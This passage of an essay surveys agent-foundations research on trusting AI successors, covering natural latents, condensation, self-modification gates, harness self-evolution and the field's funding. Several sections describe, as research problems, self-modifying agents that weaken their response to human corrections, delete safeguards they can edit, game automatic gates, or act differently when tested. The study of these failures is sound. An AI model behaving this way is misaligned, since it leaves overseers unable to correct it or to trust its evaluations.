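Under this rule, the players are betting on who forecasts better, and one of them can lose badly. If Bob gives each of ten successive observations twice the probability that Alice does, his weight relative to hers grows by a factor of 1,024. Alice agreed to this only because she expected to be the better forecaster. Critch also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He calls this unrealistic when one of them has seen things the other hasn't, and he notes that players may gain by misreporting what they believe or want. Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a policy that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto optimal.

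Demski objected that the players and the machine must share an ontology. The model is slightly more flexible, because each player may divide the world into different states as long as they agree on the machine's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of time steps. But each player must give the machine a complete model of the world and a utility function, and the machine uses these without translating between players. If it builds a successor with new concepts, Critch's theorem gives no way to carry the old utility functions over.

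### Concepts that two minds must share

To carry them over, people would need to know when one mind's concepts translate into another's. Levine asks whether an alien mind could have concepts that we cannot express in our own, and he considers natural latents a first answer. A latent variable is something an agent assumes exists to explain what it observes, as physicists did with temperature.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent. A latent is natural if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out its value. In a container of gas at equilibrium, temperature satisfies both conditions, at least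 approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half, and once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one half by measuring those in the other.

A natural latent is provably a function of any latent the other agent might use. The other agent's latent must capture everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and a natural latent contains only that. No other kind of latent has this guarantee, because the other agent might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent.

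The result still holds with small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch gives the same answer unless the coin is nearly fair, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer. The coin's bias therefore determines that answer to within about 0.12 bits.

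Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in a 2025 paper, extends this kind of result from one concept to a system of concepts. Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. The *given variables* $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the answers to questions that visitors may ask. The staff keep the information in notebooks, which are the latent variables, and label each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. $Y_A$ is the notebook labeled with the set of questions $A$. Together, the notebooks whose labels include a question must be enough to answer it.

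A visitor asks a set of questions $B$ all at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labeled with at least one of them. Storage and thinking are free, and the only cost is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch:

$$\text{cost}(B) = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A \mid \text{every } Y_C \text{ whose label } C \text{ contains } A \text{ and more}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to write something down. The entropy is conditional because the clerk always fetches the more widely labeled notebooks too, so the narrower ones needn't repeat their contents. On average, the clerk can never fetch fewer bits than $H(X_B)$, the information in the answers. A *perfect condensation* reaches that minimum for every $B$. Ordinary compression minimizes the total length instead, and may produce a single file that someone has to unpack completely to answer one question.

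Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, cat or dog in the first case and hammer or saw in the second. That makes one bit for the topic and one more for each word. The table shows the cost in bits of three ways to arrange the notebooks:

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
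|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic in a notebook labeled with words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic in a notebook labeled with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement is perfect. In the first, the topic is in every notebook, so a visitor who asks about two words has to read it twice. If visitors asked about only one word at a time, the first arrangement would do just as well, and there would be no reason to have a concept of the topic. Demski considers the assumption that visitors ask about several words at once hard to justify except by its results.

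Eisenstat's theorem is about two agents that condense the same given variables. If both condensations are perfect, then for any set of questions $A$, the first agent's notebooks that serve all of $A$ determine the second agent's notebooks that serve all of $A$, and vice versa. If both are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate, and some of the information may be in neighboring notebooks.

The exact case follows from an argument by Wentworth and Lorell. In a perfect condensation, a notebook can be reconstructed from the answer to any one question on its label. The first agent's topic notebook can therefore be reconstructed from word 1 alone or word 2 alone, and so from the second agent's notebooks for either word. Any information those two groups share is in the notebooks used for both words, so those notebooks determine the topic. Repeating this step with word 3 leaves only the second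 agent's notebook for all three words, which must therefore contain the topic.

The topic is also an exact natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once you know it. The two theories give different results when the structure has more levels. Suppose words 1 and 2 are also both singular or both plural, while word 3 has the same form in either case. No natural latent over all three words exists, because it would have to include grammatical number to explain why words 1 and 2 agree, and word 3 doesn't reveal number. Condensation adds a notebook for number, labeled with words 1 and 2. It also counts information specific to a single word as a latent, which the theory of natural latents does not.

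### From translation to trust

In January 2026 Demski wrote that he hoped researchers would soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a formalism that handles changes of ontology, and that most of this hope came from condensation. Condensation bears directly on the ontological crisis because, if an agent and its successor both condense the same variables well, whatever the agent called a person must correspond to something in the successor's concepts, even if the successor thinks in terms the agent doesn't know. The agent could then state what it wants protected without knowing those terms in advance. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth proposes a similar use for his own work, which is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target and then redirect the AI's search toward it.

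The agent and the successor still have to start from the same given variables. Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and relevance* that they must agree on which questions exist, such as what certain instruments read, though they can disagree on some answers. Both theories also compare descriptions of a single probability distribution. But a successor is useful because it predicts better than its maker, so the theorems apply most directly to subjects on which it has learned nothing new.

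Translation may also be too slow to be useful. The theorems establish that one agent's concepts are a function of the other's, but not that anyone can compute the function. For example, a message sent with public-key encryption is a function of the encrypted text and the public key, but an eavesdropper has no practical way to recover the message. One of the theory's main limitations, according to Demski's review, is that it ignores how much computation is required. This brings back the problem of logical omniscience, because an agent that could work out every such translation could probably also work out what its successor will do.

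Some data have no good condensation. One example is two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables determine the third, so the total information is two bits, but no two of them share any information that could go in a common notebook. If each variable has its own notebook, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits. Putting all the information in one notebook means reading two bits even for a question about a single coin. Every other arrangement also requires reading more bits than necessary for some question, and two agents may settle on different compromises.

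In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) seeks conditions loose enough to fit interesting data but strict enough to keep the agreement between agents. His clearest example uses a collection of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, and each die contributes to many observations, so agents that condense the data well will find the same biases. He considers such examples artificial and has some reason to think natural data, such as the colors in a visual scene, won't meet his conditions. In a random walk, one agent might summarize the path by its position at the halfway point and then at the quarter points, while another chooses different points. Neither summary translates exactly into the other, but a few positions from one nearly determine each position in the other. This approximate translation could be enough for trust, because a successor that represents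 a person through several concepts together can still protect people.

The theory also needs a version for individual objects, since an agent deciding about a successor considers one particular program, not a probability distribution over programs. In this version, the size of a notebook is the length of an actual string, which can't be shorter than one bit. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen illustrates the problem this causes with a long series of random bits, 70 percent of which are ones. Each bit carries only about 0.88 bits of information but takes a whole bit to write down, so an agent gains nothing by having a concept of the 70 percent. Demski suggests symbols with fractional lengths, and Gillen describes a similar idea of Eisenstat's, in which the most general notebook assigns probabilities to the contents of the others. Demski isn't yet sure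 of the best way to work this out.

Experiments have barely begun. Kirchner computed condensation costs for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder can extract such features by describing each of a model's internal states with a few directions from a large learned set. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, its features achieved 86 percent of the best possible saving. On the openings of children's stories, it beat principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the states vary most, and both beat random directions. But when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, the older method did better, because the autoencoder had split the choice into many yes-or-no features. These results show that the cost can rank ways of extracting concepts. The claim that matters for trust is that two good sets of concepts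 agree. Kirchner has not tested this, but proposes to do so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points.

Even a proof that a successor shares people's concepts would fall short of a tiling theorem, because condensation doesn't include actions or utilities. A successor needs an accurate concept of a person whether it is protecting people or deceiving them. A tiling theorem would have to define the agent's utility over the concepts that survive translation and show that the agent expects the successor's choices to do well by that utility. It would also have to show that translation errors are too small to reverse that judgment. This is hard to guarantee because a successor that optimizes hard will look for the cases that score best under a slightly wrong translation of "person".

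## Restating self-modification for trained AI systems

The tiling theorems assume an agent with an explicit utility function and a known rule for making choices, and nobody can extract either from a trained AI system. Developers who let such a system modify itself rely on automatic tests instead. The system proposes a change to its prompts, code or weights, and the change takes effect if it passes. Several papers since 2025 have restated the old questions about successors for this kind of loop. Their results are easier to connect with practice than the tiling theorems, but most leave out the agent's own judgment of its successor.

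### The update that is good only if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls the automatic check a gate. An agent is a program $p$, and a proposed update is another program $q$. The gate $V$ examines both and must always finish, returning 1 to accept the update or 0 to reject it. People want the update to raise the true score $J$, which may be impossible to compute. The proof needs only a very simple score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

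A gate is *sound* if it accepts only updates that raise the true score, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The first theorem is that no gate is both. Suppose that $V$ were, and let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now write a program $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ and outputs the opposite of its verdict:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, lets a program use its own code in this way. The program $q$ always halts because the gate does. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$, so the gate is not complete.

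The argument works for almost any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its expected reward in a simulated environment. It requires only that one program score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953, which rules out a general method for deciding nontrivial questions about what programs compute. Their contribution is the explicit candidate, an extreme version of the familiar problem that a system that can predict the gate can fit its proposals to the gate instead of to the developers' aims.

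Making the gate unpredictable doesn't solve the problem. A reflective oracle can answer at random when a program contradicts it, but the same approach fails for the gate. Suppose a gate that flips coins accepts every real improvement with a probability of at least two-thirds and every other update with a probability of at most one-third. An ordinary program could check every possible outcome of the coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that is at least half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but a proposer that sees which updates pass can gradually learn to predict the gate.

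The second theorem shows that no program can always solve the search version of the problem, which requires finding one good update rather than judging every update. A searcher receives the agent $p$ and the code of the generator that proposes updates, and it must return an improvement if the generator's list contains one. Suppose the generator proposes $q$ first and then only copies of $p$, where $q$ outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$ and 1 if the searcher does anything else. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ is no better than $p$. If it returns a copy of $p$, that is no improvement either. If it returns nothing, it has missed $q$, which is now an improvement.

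Both theorems are less restrictive than they seem. A gate that rejects every update is sound, and so is a more useful gate that accepts an update only with a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The second gate misses infinitely many real improvements. For example, a program that runs forever scores 0, so any program that outputs 1 improves on it, but no fixed proof system can prove non-halting for every program that runs forever. But developers can tolerate missed improvements much more easily than harmful updates, so the theorems mostly rule out something few developers need.

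### A rising score and a falling ability

Developers can also avoid the problem by limiting how long their tests run. The third theorem of Moser and colleagues limits each candidate to $T$ steps, and also limits the number of proposals and the time spent generating them. A searcher can then run every candidate and return the first one whose *measured* score, the score within the time limit, beats the current agent's. The troublesome candidate would have to run the searcher inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. All three theorems have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step.

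This guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original program gets all of them right but takes too long on every one. Each update makes one slow, correct answer fast and turns another slow, correct answer into a wrong one:

| Version | Correct in time (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | All correct answers (true score) |
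|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that perfectly evaluates the measured score accepts all five updates. This involves no self-reference, and nobody is trying to fool the gate.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. By the end of this example, a longer test helps only if the developers have kept the old versions. Version 5 gets five answers right however long it runs, so testing it alone doesn't reveal the loss. The developers can see the loss by giving version 0 the same extra time, because it then scores ten. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

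The recovery under time limits also leaves out what made trusting successors hard. The searcher runs each candidate on every input that counts, so it is like an agent that has already read its successor's complete plan.

### Losing the ability to learn

Most successors are useful because they can handle untested cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that modifies itself can still learn from examples well enough to handle such cases. They use a standard definition, under which a family of predictors is learnable if some number of examples is enough to come close to the family's best predictor with high probability. That number may depend on how close the learner has to come, but not on the source of the examples. Learnability depends on the family's capacity, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that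 the family can label in every possible way.

One of their examples is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 1, it can label two points in all four possible ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because a straight line crosses zero only once. Its capacity is therefore 2, and with degree $d$ it is $d + 1$. Suppose the learner has 20 examples and raises the degree whenever that improves its fit. By degree 19 it can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label the next example correctly.

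Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that the set of all predictors an agent could reach through any series of modifications it would accept is learnable if and only if the set has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity at each stage is not enough. A family with a single predictor has zero capacity, but an agent that can swap that predictor for any other can still fit anything.

The proposed remedy is to accept a modification only if it passes two checks. The new family of predictors must stay inside a collection whose capacity the developers limited in advance, and the error on separate validation examples must fall by more than inaccurate measurement could explain. Suppose each measured error rate is within 2 percentage points of the true one, and the developers want a real improvement of at least 1 point from each modification. The measured error must then fall by at least 5 points, because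 the two measurements could together be off by 4. If the agent starts with a true error rate of 30 percent and the best predictor in the collection has 10 percent, it can make at most 20 such modifications.

The theorem establishes when a guarantee disappears, but it doesn't show that learning fails. A learner that penalizes high degrees can still learn a polynomial rule of any degree, although the number of examples it needs depends on the rule. Large neural networks can memorize random labels, yet they often predict new cases well when the labels aren't random. Wang and colleagues construct agents that keep modifying themselves until no guarantee is left, but those agents' utility rises with capacity itself.

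In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) come closer to the purpose of tiling. They argue that passing tests today does not show that people will be able to correct a system after it has changed itself. They call a self-modifying agent *teachable* if it can still learn from corrections and other new information from people after any modifications it may make. In their simplest example, a learner responds to both task reward and human corrections, and its modifications gradually reduce the weight on the corrections. If each modification halved that weight, after ten of them a correction would move the learner about a thousandth as far as before, while its performance on tasks could stay the same or improve. This can happen even if the agent has no goal of avoiding correction, as long as such changes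 raise its reward.

The paper reports a small synthetic study in which corrections became less effective while visible competence stayed nearly the same. It also suggests testing directly how strongly a batch of corrections affects the learner. Such a test could detect a loss of teachability, but would not give the agent a reason to prevent one. The paper expects pressure on the agent to become less teachable, because corrections can interfere with whatever it is maximizing. Teachability is therefore a good candidate for a property people would want to tile, and a tiling theorem would have to give conditions under which an agent chooses to keep it.

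### One successful update and no more

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) considers a more limited kind of self-modification that is already in use. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites its harness, which consists of the prompts, code, tools and orchestration around the model. The agent proposes modifications after looking at tasks it has failed. The danger is that a modification might fix those failures but make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well.

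Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution to the overall score from tasks it used to fail, and $D$ the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it used to do successfully. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1 - Z)\,D.$$

Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks, and a modification raises its success on those by 25 points. That adds 0.4 × 25 = 10 points overall. If performance on the other 60 percent changes by 5 points on average, the worst case is a loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the net gain is at least 7 points. Developers can only estimate these quantities from samples, so the paper's validation rule subtracts the possible errors and accepts a modification only if a positive gain remains.

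Gains guaranteed in this way add up. Five modifications with guaranteed gains of 2 points each yield at least 10 points in total, and the chance that any guarantee is wrong is at most the sum of the chances at each step. This is compatible with the chain of updates that lowered the true score, because the two results make different assumptions. Cai and colleagues assume that the reward measures what people want and that the validation tasks represent what users ask for. In Moser and colleagues' example, the measured score ignores slow answers that people value. The harness guarantees also require new reference data after each update, since the successor fails at different tasks from its predecessor.

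Even under these assumptions, one validated update guarantees nothing about later ones. Cai and colleagues prove this with four equally common tasks. The original agent succeeds only at the last task. Its first modification makes it succeed at the first task as well, so its score rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Now consider two cases that are identical up to this point, including the language model, test results and successor. In one case, the successor's next modification adds the second task and raises the score to 3/4. In the other, neither that modification nor any later one affects any task, so the score stays at 1/2. No measurement from before the first update could have distinguished the two cases.

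The proof allows any relation between a harness's code and its behavior, and real harnesses may be more regular. The proof is also about progress stopping, and validation would still catch a later update that did harm. But the example shows that a validation test measures only how well the successor does users' tasks, while further progress depends on how good it is at producing successors of its own. In the tiling setting, an agent judging a successor has to consider which successors it would go on to choose.

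Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. They generated modifications in three ways, with 96 attempts each. Only 2 of the 288 attempts passed validation, but in repeated tests on separate tasks, between 26 and 39 percent of the attempts from each method appeared to meet the researchers' target. Further runs of one rejected modification supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. A cautious gate can therefore miss improvements because it has too little data, long before the limits of computation matter. Confirming a further gain also gets harder as agents improve. In the worst case, the number of test runs needed rises at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one.

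### Who guards the gate

In all these gate models, the agent proposes candidates, and people choose the score, validation tasks and threshold used to judge them. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the gate never has to endorse a successor that uses the gate's own proof system. But these models no longer explain why the agent would leave the gate alone.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper. Their guarantee holds only if the program that enforces the two checks stays fixed, or if every change to that program preserves the limit on capacity. If an agent can modify the program, another safeguard must protect it, and that safeguard needs protection too. They don't claim to have solved this regress. For example, if the limit on capacity reduces an agent's reward by 3 points, an agent that chooses by expected reward and can edit the limit will remove it.

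In tiling, the agent itself judges each modification, so a theorem has to show that it would choose to keep the limit. Such a proof would solve the problem without outside enforcement, but the existing theorems don't prove this. Under the UDT theorem, an agent can drop any safeguard that doesn't affect its utility. A gate can protect such a safeguard for as long as someone can enforce the gate.

The statistical gates retain part of Vingean reflection. If a successor does well on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, developers can expect it to do about as well on the next 1,000 without predicting any of its answers. This assumes that the later tasks come from the same source as the tested ones. The assumption fails if the successor can tell a test from real use and acts differently in each. Cai and colleagues consider a milder case, where users bring different tasks to the new agent because it is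 better. They subtract the possible effect of this shift from the guaranteed gain, but developers have to bound the shift before they release the update.

Another option is to ask a person to decide. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems apply only to fully automatic gates, not to those that consult a human. The person may be able to correct a bad measure of success, but they still face the original problem of judging a successor whose actions they can't predict.

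### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about. The team, mostly from Google, includes Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI they adapt using Demski and Garrabrant's idea of embedded agency. AIXI predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, but its hypotheses don't cover the actions themselves. The new agents predict their own actions along with their observations. Each of their hypotheses describes a *universe* that contains the agent, its way of learning and everything around it. The paper connects this with current AI systems, since the large pretrained models behind them can also predict both what an agent will observe and what it will do.

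Self-prediction affects an agent's decisions because its own choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as given always does better by defecting. An agent that expects a 90 percent chance of the other matching its choice values cooperation at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defection at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. It does so whenever that chance is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

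Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent can form such expectations without access to the other's code. Their agents, like AIXI, give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that groups of these agents come to play approximately a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others.

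That proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent's hypotheses must include the actual universe. This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agents, and each agent has hypotheses about all the others. The paper satisfies it with reflective oracles, so its ideal agents have foresight that makes Vingean reflection unnecessary. Unlike the gate models, the framework keeps the embedded agent, but it removes the limit on what an agent can compute.

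An agent can also predict itself accurately without trusting itself. These agents update on what they see, so in the counterfactual mugging, accurate self-prediction would lead them to pay $1 for the rewrite. A theory of this kind can therefore describe how an agent will change through learning without showing that the agent would choose to stay as it is.

### Whether the learning algorithm should stay fixed

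A gate that nobody can change is one case of a more general proposal from the reader who asked Demski about a learning algorithm with a fixed top level. The AI system below that level could still become very powerful. Current deep learning fits this description, because the training procedure stays the same while it produces a network that nobody fully understands. The reader expected the desirable properties of the resulting system to be easier to prove, or at least to argue for informally, than those of a system that can rewrite everything.

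The gate results give this proposal some support. Each guarantee depends on a part that doesn't change, such as a time limit, a capacity limit or a validation rule. With that part in place, the guarantees can cover systems whose inner workings are unknown.

Demski's objection was that such a system might contain *inner agents* with their own views about self-improvement. Suppose a fixed training procedure produces a network that writes software, and a developer asks the network to write the code for its replacement. An agent inside the network may then be choosing a successor, even though the training procedure has not changed. Demski also thought that studying what the algorithm converges to was not enough, because any interesting learning system would take too long to converge.

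The reader answered that a good guarantee for the whole system would already cover inner agents, because it would imply that any badly aligned part was too limited, or too well contained, to improve itself. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how to obtain such a guarantee. The reader also doubted that people could work out how to set up such training within two decades.

The harness example partly supports Demski. Its language model is fixed, but the agent that proposes modifications changes with each update, because the harness is part of that agent. Still, his reply doesn't establish that theorists must deal with unrestricted self-improvement. A fixed gate could limit what an inner agent can change, if the agent can't get around it. Much therefore depends on whether people can enforce such a limit on a system that may be more capable than they are.

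The two also had different aims. The reader wanted alignment good enough for a single decisive act that would reduce the danger from AI. Demski was more optimistic about finding safety criteria and designs that many researchers could accept and that could be applied to commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. A single project could more easily decide to keep its learning algorithm fixed than a whole industry could.

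Another reader proposed a small experiment in which the experimenter takes a program with an explicit goal that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, and damages its code slightly without changing the goal. The damaged program then has a reason to turn itself back into the original. Once it can do so correctly, the experimenter increases the damage and tries again. This would take few resources and would test self-modification without a theory of everything the program might become. But players can fill a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 orders, so the program could check a repair by playing out every game. The experiment would involve trust only if the game were too large to check this way.

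### Guessing what the theory would advise

On his MATS page, Demski describes a second, more speculative line of work, which he calls "guessing ahead". To help with trained systems before better theorems exist, he tries to guess what advice a mature theory of trust would give AI engineers. He then uses the guesses to find ideas for near-term machine-learning research that might make AI systems like today's safer. By mid-January 2026, he had written up some of these ideas and found someone interested in trying experiments based on them.

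The example of the agent with no reason to keep its log suggests one such guess, though it isn't his. If an agent preserves only what matters to its utility, a system trained so that a complete log helps it meet its own objective might keep the log more often than an ordinary system would. Engineers could test this by letting both systems edit their harnesses and comparing how often each keeps the log.

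A positive result would be useful to engineers but weak evidence for the theory, because someone could easily have had the same idea without it. A negative result would not refute a theorem that nobody has proved yet. A guess would supply the kind of example Dewey found missing only if it followed from the theory and recommended something engineers would not have tried anyway.

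## Money and an institutional home

Tiling theorems have no commercial market, so the people who work on them depend on donors and on organizations willing to employ them. MIRI was the main employer for about a decade, until its Agent Foundations team left in June 2024. To keep the group, MIRI's leaders had considered giving it a different focus or making it independent under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that isn't a charity itself. Under sponsorship, the team would have been funded by donations restricted to its own work. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense.

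In an online discussion of the decision, a member of MIRI's staff said that MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations because its leaders had too little hope for it. MIRI still paid for some other alignment research and expected to pay for more. The staff member still thought it was good that work on agent foundations existed.

Critics found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's new priority of halting AI development. One argued that a pause is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, so an organization that wants a pause should also want the research to continue. Another said a delay's value is its length multiplied by the rate of research progress during it. If a treaty stretched five years into ten but research ran at half its former speed, researchers would get no further.

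This argument gives anyone who favors a pause a reason to want alignment research. It doesn't show which kind is worth doing, and MIRI's leaders had judged this kind unlikely to pay off. The closure did the most harm if nobody else took on the researchers, because people who leave a small field for other jobs may not be available when a pause begins.

### An umbrella and an agenda

Some people who valued the research welcomed the split. MIRI could now take controversial political positions without tying the researchers to them, and the researchers might raise money from donors who disagreed with MIRI. Someone helping the team find a fiscal sponsor had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research should be ready for a time when AI systems could help with it. After talking with the team, they concluded that a separate organization would be healthier because it could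 raise its own funds, control its own budget and choose its own research, whereas a team inside MIRI would work for leaders who had lost faith in it.

The short-term plan was an umbrella organization that would host individual researchers. The team had not settled on a leader or an agenda, and the helper hoped it would. Another participant doubted that the researchers should try to agree on an agenda, and thought they should get help collaborating and let any convergence come from exploration. The helper mostly accepted this, but added that a common direction would be welcome if it didn't stop people from pursuing what looked most promising to them.

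Later work gives some support for letting researchers work independently. Payor returned to the Löbian obstacle after Demski had lost interest in it, and Eisenstat developed condensation. An agenda agreed in 2024 could easily have left out one or the other. But researchers who set their own agendas have no particular reason to attempt problems that combine different lines of work, such as connecting condensation with decision theory. An umbrella organization could pay two of them to spend a few months on that problem, which would require much less agreement than a common agenda.

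The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) was an attempt to build an umbrella organization, and it applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. One of the people involved later admitted that it had received relatively little, that researchers would probably keep applying for funds individually, and that a more structured organization would be welcome to take over. Another supporter of the idea complained that there was still no new institutional home.

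### Five percent of one donor's grants

AFFINE had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round, and the recommendations came to $34.33 million, all of it Tallinn's money. Seven entries on the list went to people and groups in or near agent foundations:

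| Recipient | Recommended grant | Charity that receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | Ashgro |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | MIRI (half) and Ashgro (half) |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | Ashgro |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
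| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |

The seven entries together come to about $1.67 million, or 5 percent of the total. Payor's grant was slightly larger than the recommended amount, because the fund had already awarded him $210,000 in advance and the larger sum stands. At $150,000 a year for each researcher's pay and overheads, $1.67 million would support eleven people for one year. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, had a recommendation of $2.035 million, more than all seven entries combined.

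Tallinn gave less than 5 percent of the total for the problems of trust in successors. Each grant is for general support, so the recipients decide what to work on. Wentworth and Lorell study natural latents, and CORAL works on a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Eisenstat and Payor, whose two grants make up 2.3 percent of the total, have each proved a limited tiling result, but much of Eisenstat's recent work is on condensation. Demski has no entry of his own.

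The way the fund chooses its grants suits unusual research. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The system is designed to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. AFFINE's algorithm design project got $64,000 from the three evaluators on a track concerned with freedom, $15,000 from an average of all the evaluators' estimates, and nothing from the six evaluators on the main track. The main track evaluators did recommend $251,000 for Eisenstat. One of them was Soares, whose pessimism had contributed to the closing of MIRI's team, though the fund doesn't publish which evaluators recommended which grants.

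The same method makes the money hard to rely on. The evaluators change with every round, and a grant one year does not guarantee another. A round takes six to eight months. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and planned to announce the main recommendations in September. That range includes three new themes (climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement), which leaves $14 million to $28 million for the main round. If agent foundations kept its 5 percent share, it would get between $0.7 million and $1.4 million, less than in 2025. But the fund underestimated its 2025 round, which it had expected to total at most $20 million.

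Researchers without an employer also need a fiscal sponsor before they can apply, so the charities in the table's last column are the closest thing some of them have to an institution. MIRI decided against sponsoring the whole team in 2024, but it is listed as the sponsor for half of Eisenstat's grant. A sponsor can handle the accounts, but it doesn't provide colleagues, or a salary once the grant runs out.

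### Other possible funders

MIRI could now afford a team of this kind. It reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that its December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026 it received another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and of the foundation Good Ventures. The seven grants in the table add up to about a tenth of that $16.3 million. But MIRI raised the money after turning to public communication and policy, so Moskovitz's gift is weak evidence that he or Good Ventures would pay for agent foundations. The gift does suggest that donors who worry about smarter-than-human AI have far more money than this research receives.

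Some public money is available for neighboring subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds alignment research through its Alignment Project. The project's research agenda on learning theory, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, is mainly about how trained networks behave in situations unlike their training data, but two of its questions are close to embedded agency. For the first, *Learning Theory* asks for guarantees about agents that real hardware can run, rather than ideal reasoners that no computer could implement, and cites work by Vanessa Kosoy, who leads CORAL. For the second, it asks for a formal model of an agent that calls other models and executes code as part of its own reasoning, as current AI systems do, and a proof of how well the agent learns what the code does.

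An answer to either question could help a theory of successors, but neither question is about whether an agent would choose to keep its goals when it changes itself. A tiling researcher might fit the work to the program by treating self-trust as something an agent learns, as the attempt to replace omniscience with experience does. The proposal would still compete with others that match the program's questions more directly.

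A new nonprofit may offer another route. *Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced a large research organization that aims for high confidence in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligence. They plan a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, all of which could fail. Tiling has a similar purpose and is similarly unlikely to succeed, so an organization run this way could reasonably hire a few people to work on it.

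### One researcher's income

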